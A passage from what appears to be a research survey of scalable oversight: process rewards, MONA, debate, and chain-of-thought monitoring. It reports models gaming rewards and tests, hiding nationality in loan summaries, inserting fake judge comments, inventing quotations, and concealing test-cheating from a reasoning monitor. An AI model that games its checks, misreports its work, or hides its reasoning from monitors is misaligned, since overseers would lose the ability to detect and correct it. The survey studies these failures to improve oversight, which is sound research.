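Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax", since the method they considered safer was also more accurate. They added that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics. But their experiment only used step scores to select among solutions, so it couldn't show how training a solver on those scores would affect its accuracy. Developing the method also took substantial human work, with 800,000 labels. The labelers weren't quite weak overseers, because they could see the correct final answers.

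Training turned out to be harder. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Summation* that DeepSeek, which developed the reasoning model R1, had listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Cheng's team trained a process reward model on PRM800K, used it to train solvers, and traced much of the trouble to how reinforcement learning assigns credit. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. In this example with made-up scores, the solver writes three sensible planning steps, one correct calculation and two wrong ones.

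| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| Plan 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Plan 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Correct calculation | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| First error | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Second error | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Under the sum, all the planning steps get positive credit and all the calculations get negative credit, including the correct one. The solver learns to plan and then stop, as happened in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. They instead give the worst score to every step up to the worst one, and no credit to later steps. Training on step scores then roughly matched the accuracy of training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps, but only with this rule. Their best model also used checked answers for a tenth of its training signal.

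Rewarding individual steps has improved accuracy in other experiments. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions from a small open model and found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with correct answers, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with wrong answers. A single reward for the whole solution gives its correct and incorrect steps the same score. Scoring the steps separately gave higher accuracy than the other training methods tested on six benchmarks.

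Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, replaced the reward for right answers with a score from 0 to 10 for the reasoning, based on criteria written for each problem. On a set of competition problems, the share that the solver got right at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from about 58% to 84%. When only solutions with sound reasoning were counted, the share rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This is a negative tax in training, but the overseer was strong. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and supplied the example scores, while the solver had only 4 billion parameters. Gemini also judged the final solutions, although human checks found that it didn't favor the new model.

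### Approval without later rewards

The sum rule went wrong because later scores changed the credit for earlier steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes that influence for a different reason. An agent that gets credit for later rewards can use one step to set up a deception that earns reward in a later step. The Google DeepMind method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent this even if the overseer can't recognize the deception.

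In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Bigr],$$

where $r$ is the reward for a step and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops the sum and maximizes

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps she expects to be useful. She can ask the agent for reasons or have research done before she decides, but she must not base her approval on the action's actual results.

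Process supervision doesn't provide this protection if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. To isolate the difference, Farquhar and colleagues gave both agents the same rewards in their main experiments and changed only whether later rewards counted. They used three test environments:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model writes test cases for a programming task and then a program, which earns reward for passing those tests. The first reward checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the task. Under ordinary training, the model wrote trivial tests and programs that passed them but did badly on hidden tests. The MONA model earned less reward but did better on the hidden tests.
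- **Loan applications.** A model summarizes an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. In the invented data, cash flow points to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always does. The ordinary model scored almost perfectly without alerting the monitor. The MONA model scored about 70%.
- **Camera Dropbox.** An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it sees this happen. The agent can block the camera with a box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data that the ordinary agent ended up cheating 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

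The loan summaries show how a change in presentation can carry hidden information. For two applicants with identical finances, the Welsh applicant's summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the English applicant's stressed how little disposable income was left. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's didn't. The penalty for mentioning nationality didn't cause this, since the ordinary model behaved much the same when the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions.

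These environments are simple, and the researchers built them to make cheating easy to observe. In the programming test, they first had to prompt the model to write bad code because it already did the tasks well.

### Good strategies the overseer can't endorse

MONA excludes any plan whose early steps look unhelpful to the overseer, even if the plan is good. In this invented example, an agent can start one of three plans.

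| Plan | Later reward the overseer expects | Later reward recorded | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Brilliant but baffling | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Undetected hack | 2 | 10 | 0 |

Ordinary training does not favor the brilliant plan over the hack, because both have a recorded reward of 10. MONA leads to the familiar plan, which has a real value of 5. If ordinary training produces the hack, which is worth 0, with probability $p$, its average real value is $10(1-p)$, so MONA does better only when $p$ is above one half. That threshold would be much lower if the hack were catastrophic.

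Farquhar and colleagues give Move 37 as an example of a strategy that training with MONA would probably not have produced. The program AlphaGo played the move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and top players first took it for a blunder but later saw that it was brilliant. Missing such a move in Go would bring no offsetting benefit, because the rules define winning exactly and there is no faulty reward to exploit.

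An agent that depends on the overseer's understanding can still do better than she could herself. Suppose her approval of each action equals the reward she would expect if she took over after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent then does at least as well as she would from any situation, because it matches or improves on her choice at every step. Explanations could get more good plans approved, since she might endorse a baffling move once she understood the reason for it, but they also give the agent another way to mislead her.

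The restriction on approval matters in practice. In one version of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and its result served as approval for the summary. The summarizing model again learned to convey nationality through tone. Heath instead took approval from classifiers trained to predict intended and hacked behavior. The agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have needed more training. The run also doesn't test MONA's main advantage, because classifiers trained to predict hacks already have information that a weak overseer might lack.

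MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In a blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe agents that wrote programs with a separate case for each test instead of solving the task. They consider such cheating easier to detect than a plan spread over many steps. The overseer can make the steps smaller, but she still has to judge each one.

### Gaming the step scores

When the judge is a trained model, the solver can learn its weaknesses. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small solver on hard competition problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With a Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With a Qwen scorer, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The solver had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence: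 "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence contains no error. The Qwen scorer looks for the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward. Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule has the same weakness, because a solver that never attempts a calculation can't get a low score for one. They also found solvers that wrote a single step or none. But Tiwari and colleagues' solver was so small that it could hardly solve these problems to begin with. Their experiment shows that step scores can rise without any improvement in mathematics, but it doesn't show that rewarding those scores would ruin a capable model.

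Other exploits depend on how the trainer combines the step scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes solvers that kept adding steps when the reward included the average step score. Under a different method that didn't penalize the number of steps, they put the whole solution into a single step. Dividing the same derivation into different steps can change the reward, even though it changes only the presentation.

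In longer tasks, rewarding approved steps can lead an agent to neglect the final result. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on a video-editing agent rewarded for good habits, such as inspecting the footage, as well as for the finished task. Late in training, it kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result, so its process reward rose as its outcome reward fell. Phasing out the process reward between the 20th and 30th training updates reduced the problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 from training on outcomes alone.

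### Different reasoning or more acceptable steps

A step score may rise because the content is better or only because the wording is more appealing. To separate the two, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained solver's solutions without changing the mathematics. With the Skywork scorer, the average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 in training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy was too low for most of it to have come from better mathematics. Testing the scorer before training might not have revealed the problem, since rewording ordinary solutions barely changed the scores from a larger Skywork model.

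Mang and colleagues give better evidence that the reasoning itself changed. The solver they trained on right answers often took what they call miracle steps, where the correct answer appears after a failed or irrelevant derivation. Training on reasoning scores reduced these from 175 to 50. Cases where the solver skipped a necessary check, such as making sure it wasn't dividing by zero, fell from 232 to 113. Slips that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions became longer and more detailed. The solver also found answers to problems it had previously failed in 1,024 attempts, which new wording alone can't explain.

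The drop in miracle steps is harder to interpret. Mang and colleagues asked the solver trained on right answers to answer without reasoning. On problems where it had taken a miracle step, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses 83% of the time, compared with 63% on problems where its solution had another flaw but reached the right answer. The solver may have memorized some answers, though they note that the evidence is only correlational. A solver trained on reasoning scores could still recall an answer and then write a valid derivation for it. It would get the same reward as for working the answer out, because the score depends only on the text.

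Like a translated proof, such a derivation can show that the answer is right but not how well the solver would do on a new problem. To test that, the solver needs problems whose answers it can't have memorized. Error counts for a whole test set also can't show how often the solver switched to a different method instead of filling in missing steps in the old one. Measuring that requires comparing its solutions to the same problems before and after training.

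## When judges approve more answers but not more correct ones

A solver can raise its step scores without getting any better at mathematics, and training can raise people's approval in the same way. A judge's approval rate is the share of answers she accepts. If a share $p$ of the answers are right, and she accepts a share $a$ of the right ones and $b$ of the wrong ones, her approval rate is

$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b.$$

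Checkability depends only on $a$, which measures completeness, and $b$, which measures failures of soundness. In this made-up example, a judge approves 45 of 100 answers at first. The other rows show four changes that would each raise the number approved to 55.

| What changed | Right answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total approved | Judge's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
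| Nothing yet | 50 | 35 (70%) | 10 (20%) | 45 | 25 |
| More answers are right | 70 | 49 (70%) | 6 (20%) | 55 | 27 |
| Right answers are easier to confirm | 50 | 45 (90%) | 10 (20%) | 55 | 15 |
| The judge is more lenient | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 (30%) | 55 | 25 |
| Wrong answers are more convincing | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 (40%) | 55 | 35 |

Checkability improves only when correct answers become easier to confirm. A judge who is merely more lenient accepts more correct and incorrect answers, and makes as many mistakes as before.

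Her overall accuracy isn't enough to tell these cases apart either. When more answers are right, her mistakes rise from 25 to 27, although she accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. This happens because she is more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one, and there are now more right answers. A study therefore has to report separately how many answers are right, how many of the right ones judges accept, and how many of the wrong ones they accept.

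### Training for human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how people's judgments change when a model is trained for their approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then train the main model to get high scores from it.

The judges in both tasks had the relevant information but little time to use it. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could read the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten computing students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run their own tests.

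For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. Training considerably changed the evaluators' verdicts but barely changed how often the answers were right.

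| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. The table doesn't show how often evaluators accepted right answers, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. If about half the passage answers were right throughout, the first row implies that the acceptance rate rose by about 22 percentage points for wrong answers and fell by about 10 for right ones.

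Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and one began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, they were more coherent and sometimes included invented statistics. The wrong programs became more complicated and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%, but only the trained model's passed every test the evaluator wrote. Training had changed the code itself as well as its readability. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

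### Objections and a partial replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the training code. It cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models, which didn't see the passage, couldn't distinguish a true argument from a plausible one. In the programming task, the training code cut off about a third of the prompts. It also limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

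Chandna and colleagues then reran the passage task with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, prompted it to reason before answering, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing context wasn't the only cause of the original result.

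Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Nobody has measured how many wrong answers people would accept from a model that is right 72% of the time. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strongly ordinary training responds to it. Their doubt seems justified. The human results show that wrong answers can become much more convincing when a model can't learn which answers are correct and the reward can't distinguish them from wrong ones. They are weak evidence about training without those two problems. In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, and the resulting model misled people far less often when it was wrong.

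### Debates about a text the judge can't see

A judge might make fewer mistakes if someone argued against the answer. The guarantees for debate assume that the debaters play well and that the judge can reliably decide the final small question, so experiments are needed to find out whether real judges benefit. Many early experiments used the same collection of long passages as Wen and colleagues, but the judge couldn't read the full text. A debater could supply the information the judge lacked by quoting from the passage.

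In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the passage wrote one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both did not make judges more accurate. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counterarguments, and judges again did about as well without any arguments. Both studies tested the debate format with human arguments, not with trained or prompted models.

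Later experiments on hidden passages gave better results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for an answer that may be wrong. Human judges did better with debate when the debaters were skilled people, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that debate was not effective with GPT-4 as the debater. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used models that were prompted, not trained, to debate, and made them more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the best. The more persuasive debaters helped judges reach the right answer more often. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, has since developed this selection method further.

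Consultancy, in which a lone advocate argues for an answer, shows why persuasiveness alone doesn't help a judge find the correct one. In an earlier experiment described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an AI judge believed the advocate about 90% of the time. If half the advocates are defending wrong answers, such a judge accepts at least 40 wrong answers per 100 cases and can't be more than 60% accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters instead of only prompting them. Although the judge still couldn't see the story, its accuracy rose as the debaters became more skilled. According to the talk, debate was the only method tested that had this effect to a significant degree.

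Debate may help largely by finding the relevant passage for the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text herself. A weak overseer often can't tell whether a program or proof is right even with all of it in front of her, and quotations don't solve that problem.

### Debates before a less able judge

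Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), tested judges that were smaller, less capable models than the debaters. They prompted the debaters but didn't train them. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently do better than asking the judge to answer directly.

Elasky and colleagues also used prompts alone, testing five pairs of models. The stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy criticized the solution, and a weaker model judged it. In three pairs, adding the critic reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, while rejection of right answers stayed about the same. They could see this gain in checkability only because they counted the two kinds of mistake separately. Consultancy had made judges more likely to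 agree with any answer, right or wrong, like the lenient judge in the table. On the programming tasks, a second independent advocate didn't close the gap, so the gain didn't come just from more computing.

In the other two pairs, debate had no effect. The critics in those pairs were no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges stopped checking for themselves. One judge worked through the problem in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It summarized the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to support a general rule, but a developer can measure both conditions before relying on debate.

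People may benefit from debate where weaker models don't. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy for people who held strong and differing beliefs about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 judgments from non-experts about unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether a market for supersonic aircraft ever existed. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, prompted but not trained for the task. Their advantage was greater knowledge and ability, not access to secret documents.

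Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but didn't change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). In this format, accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one are the same mistake, so accuracy captures both. But the debate group started below chance, which left more room for improvement, and ended only moderately above it. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

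The model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Both started much closer to a perfect score than the people did, and both were closer to the debaters in ability. The experiment therefore doesn't show that equally weak model and human judges would respond differently to the same debate.

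### Optimizing for the verdict

All of these experiments measured whether a judge reached better verdicts. Training an AI on those verdicts can reward it for finding arguments that make them worse. Kirchner and colleagues tested this in a side experiment. In their main study, training for both correctness and checkability had kept solutions readable. In the side experiment, they removed the helpful and sneaky roles and rewarded the prover only for the small verifier's score. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, then added a mix of its right and wrong solutions to the verifier's training data.

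The verifier generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy in judging the solutions did not change significantly over three rounds. This could mean that rewarding approval alone doesn't produce the legibility that the full game does. But the evidence is poor, because it comes from the same flawed pilot as the results on sneaky solutions, and learning or fatigue could have hidden a real change. People could also have accepted more of both the right and the wrong solutions, which could leave their accuracy unchanged. The main human study didn't include these solutions.

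Selecting answers by a judge's approval can also make them worse, even without training. Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many answers to each of 28 hard questions, then simulated keeping whichever of up to 20 answers a weaker model rated highest. This raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy on programming problems, while it raised accuracy by about 20 points on visual puzzles. The judge's approval alone could not have shown whether accuracy had risen or fallen. Adding a critic reversed the loss on programming problems, but choosing the most effective criticisms made no measurable difference. Then adding a rebuttal helped on programs and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal mathematical proofs.

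The strongest evidence from training is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study from August 2026. A Gemini model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller, less capable Gemini model as a fixed judge that could read the whole solution. The researchers used known answers only to measure the results, and tracked the reward, the solver's accuracy and the judge's reliability separately.

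When the solver trained only for the judge's approval, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The solver learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In debate training, the same model also learned to criticize solutions, and received more reward as a critic when the judge rejected them. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing.

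| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's approval | 72.6% |
| Judge's approval after debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The increase in peak accuracy is small. Avoiding the later collapse matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Debate also made training slower and more complicated.

The critic exploited the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers capped its criticisms at between 50 and 150 words. The cap also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to the level the stronger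 judge achieved without a reply.

A judge's approval rate can also fall while the answers improve, if she believes spurious objections and rejects correct answers. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which the DeepMind researchers discuss, the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to win with such objections.

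## Grading the chain of thought, directly and through the output

The judges in those experiments read an answer and the arguments about it. An overseer can also read the model's chain of thought. A developer can treat that text as evidence of what the model is doing, or grade it and add the grade to the reward. Experiments since 2025 suggest that grading the chain of thought can make it much less useful as evidence. In this section, "solution" means the model's final program, action or answer, and the chain of thought is evidence about the computation behind it.

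### What a weaker model can catch by reading

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI monitored a frontier reasoning model, then its most capable, during training. The model had to add features to existing software so that all the tests passed. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker programmer, prompted to look for cheating on the tests.

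During training, the model found two hacks that worked in almost every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. The researchers could find each use of these hacks afterwards with a simple text search, so they could count how many the monitor had caught.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks |
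|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

When the monitor could read the chain of thought, it missed 5% of hacks, compared with 40% when it couldn't. It also caught hacks that worked only in particular problems, such as copying a reference solution left in the files by mistake. GPT-4o-mini, an even weaker model, caught fewer hacks but was still somewhat useful as a monitor.

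The 95% figure covers two simple hacks the researchers already knew about. Nobody can count the hacks that both the monitor and the staff missed, although Baker and colleagues report finding few that the monitor missed. Still, a weak overseer did well even though nobody had trained the model to be easy to follow. This is probably because the model had learned from human writing, so the reasoning that helped it most was usually in ordinary language.

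### Adding the monitor to the reward

Baker and colleagues then tested the effect of adding the monitor's verdict to the reward. They used a less capable model on the same kind of task. The model could edit the tests, although the prompt prohibited it. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test with the model's edits in place but failed at least one after they undid those edits. The monitor read only the chain of thought.

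Under ordinary training, the model cheated more and more and usually wrote openly about doing so. By about halfway through, the monitor caught nearly all the cheating. The researchers then trained a second model that was rewarded only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. This model cheated less than the first and wrote more genuine solutions, so it had partly replaced cheating with real solutions. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it, so the model was also concealing its cheating.

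The balance between the two effects shifted during training. Baker and colleagues compared the model trained against the monitor with the ordinary model, which they had write up to 32 attempts at each problem, keeping the first one that the monitor accepted. Early on, the model trained against the monitor gave more genuine solutions than this method and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, its rate of cheating began to climb quickly, while the ordinary model's accepted solutions still rarely cheated. However, midway through training the ordinary model often used up all 32 attempts without producing one that the monitor accepted.

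A developer with a reliable measure of cheating could stop training before cheating rises and keep the early gains. But developers usually use a monitor because no such measure exists, and the monitor's readings can't replace one. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) shows this with repeated runs that differed only in their random starting point. The monitor gave the same low reading for runs that ended with little hacking and runs that ended with almost nothing but hacking.

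The main objection to Baker and colleagues' design is that it made concealment unusually easy. The monitor couldn't see the model's edits, so the model could keep cheating and change only its reasoning. If the monitor had also read the edits, solving the task honestly might have been easier than hiding a hack from it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that collects arguments on both sides, credits this objection to a comment by Josh Levy. Baker and colleagues agree that hacks this simple could go unnoticed only because the monitor saw nothing but the reasoning. They add that more complex hacks may be hard to carry out without reasoning about them openly, though they expect this protection to weaken as models improve.

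*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced the result with open models in two environments, so the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's private systems. The damage may also be partly reversible, because a model that had learned to evade a monitor wrote more correct programs after Anwar and colleagues retrained it.

### What developers give up by leaving the reasoning alone

Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" to keep reasoning useful for monitoring. They use the term both for a forgone training gain, such as the early improvement that their second model got from the monitor, and for extra computing at the time of use. For example, shorter reasoning takes less computing but gives a monitor less to read, so keeping it monitorable may require generating longer text.

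A developer can sometimes get the benefit of training a model's reasoning without training it. For example, a company that shows users the reasoning has a motive to train it, because the text must comply with the company's usage policies. The company could instead leave the reasoning untouched and have a second model write a summary for users. This resembles Kim and Lee's separation of solver and translator, and it also requires extra computation.

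The monitorability tax is what a developer loses by choosing not to reward the text, whereas the legibility tax comes from rewarding it. Baker and colleagues' experiment doesn't give a general estimate of the monitorability tax, because rewarding the text produced a clear gain only until concealment became common.

Several developers have accepted the argument, at least in principle. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, describes monitoring as a "new and fragile opportunity". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else equal. OpenAI still aims not to grade reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to *Investigating the consequences of accidentally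 grading CoT during RL* (2026).

### When the two rewards conflict

Rewarding reasoning doesn't always make it less informative. Mang and colleagues' solver, for example, improved when training scored its written derivations. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, try to predict which rewards are safe. They divide the total reward into two parts,

$$R(z,y)=R_{\text{cot}}(z)+R_{\text{out}}(y),$$

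where $z$ is the chain of thought and $y$ is the output. The first part directly affects only which words the model writes while reasoning. The second requires the model to do whatever computation produces a high-scoring output. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that the reasoning starts out transparent and that the model needs it for the task. They then ask whether text that scores well on the first part can truthfully describe a computation that scores well on the second.

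| Relation | Example of a reward on the reasoning | Can high-scoring text be truthful? | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Penalty for discussing hacks, when hacking passes the tests | No | Falls |
| Orthogonal | Bonus for writing in capital letters | Yes | None |
| Aligned | Higher score for sound steps toward the right answer | Yes, and writing it improves the output | Rises |

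The framework explains why Baker and colleagues' penalty did damage. Training rewarded the model for passing the tests, even by cheating, and for reasoning that didn't mention cheating. A model that cheated and truthfully described it could not earn both rewards. A rule about capital letters would not have had this effect, since a model can still describe a hack in capitals.

In one test task, a model has to follow a series of coin flips and report the coin's final state. Suppose the coin starts heads up and the instructions are to flip it, leave it, flip it and flip it again. A clear record might read: "Flipped, so tails. Left alone, so still tails. Flipped, so heads. Flipped, so tails." A penalty on texts above 20 words doesn't apply to this record, which has 14, so the two rewards are orthogonal.

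If the penalty applies to reasoning longer than four words, the model can't write out the full record without being penalized. It can still keep track with "T T H T", but a reader who sees only those letters can't be sure what they stand for. Kaufmann and colleagues' length penalty had a similar effect. The model abbreviated its reasoning until the researchers could no longer tell with certainty what it was about, so they classify the penalty as conflicting with the task.

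But "three flips, so tails" also has only four words, and it truthfully describes a different method, counting the flips, which works because an odd number of flips always turns the coin over. If the model can count the flips without writing them down, it can explain its answer honestly within the strict limit. Whether a length penalty conflicts with a task therefore depends on which methods the model can use and how much of each it has to write out.

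The other task was to put a backdoor into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. Kaufmann and colleagues tried different pairs of rewards in both tasks, using ordinary reinforcement learning and a version in which the model learned from feedback in its prompt. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. These results support the warning about conflicting rewards better than the prediction that aligned rewards improve monitorability.

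Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize, because the models tended to reason transparently unless the pressure was strong. That could explain why some earlier experiments that rewarded concealment didn't find it.

Nobody has shown how to classify the rewards in a real training run in advance. Suppose a developer penalizes reasoning about cheating across 1,000 coding tasks. In 950 of them, cheating can't pass the tests, so a model can earn full reward with honest reasoning about an honest solution. The other 50 have loopholes, so the penalty conflicts with the reward for passing the tests. To classify the penalty correctly, the developer would have to know which tasks have loopholes, but a developer who knew that could fix the loopholes and wouldn't need the penalty.

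*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that rewarding readable reasoning may be orthogonal to most tasks, whereas penalizing evidence of hacking tends to create conflict. Legibility would then be a safer target than good behavior. The author calls the idea tentative, and the coin example is an exception because a length limit can look like a harmless style rule but still make reasoning harder to read.

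### How a reward on the output reaches the reasoning

If grading the reasoning is risky, one alternative is to grade only the output, as Baker and colleagues recommended. But they warned that training outputs to follow usage policies might also affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) found this effect and called it feedback spillover.

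It follows from how reinforcement learning updates a model. Given a prompt $x$, a model with parameters $\theta$ writes its reasoning $z$ with probability $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ and then its output $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)$. If the reward $R$ depends only on the output, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\bigr].$$

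This formula gives the direction in which training changes the parameters. The first term makes reasoning more likely if a high-scoring output followed it, and the second makes high-scoring outputs more likely given the reasoning that came before them. Now let $R=R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{pen}}$, where $R_{\text{pen}}$ penalizes some content in the output.

The penalty can affect the reasoning through either term. The first term produces conditional spillover. A model is more likely to mention something in its output if it has just mentioned it in its reasoning, so training favors reasoning that leads to an unpenalized output. The second term changes parameters that the model also uses to write its reasoning, so a model that learns to leave something out of its outputs may start leaving it out everywhere. Drori and colleagues call this parametric spillover.

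In a made-up case of conditional spillover, a model always gets the task right, which earns a reward of 1, but it loses 1 if its output mentions reading the answer from a file. Half its chains of thought mention the file.

| Chain of thought | Chance that the output mentions the file | Average reward | Credit relative to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the file | 80% | 0.2 | −0.3 |
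| Doesn't mention it | 20% | 0.8 | +0.3 |

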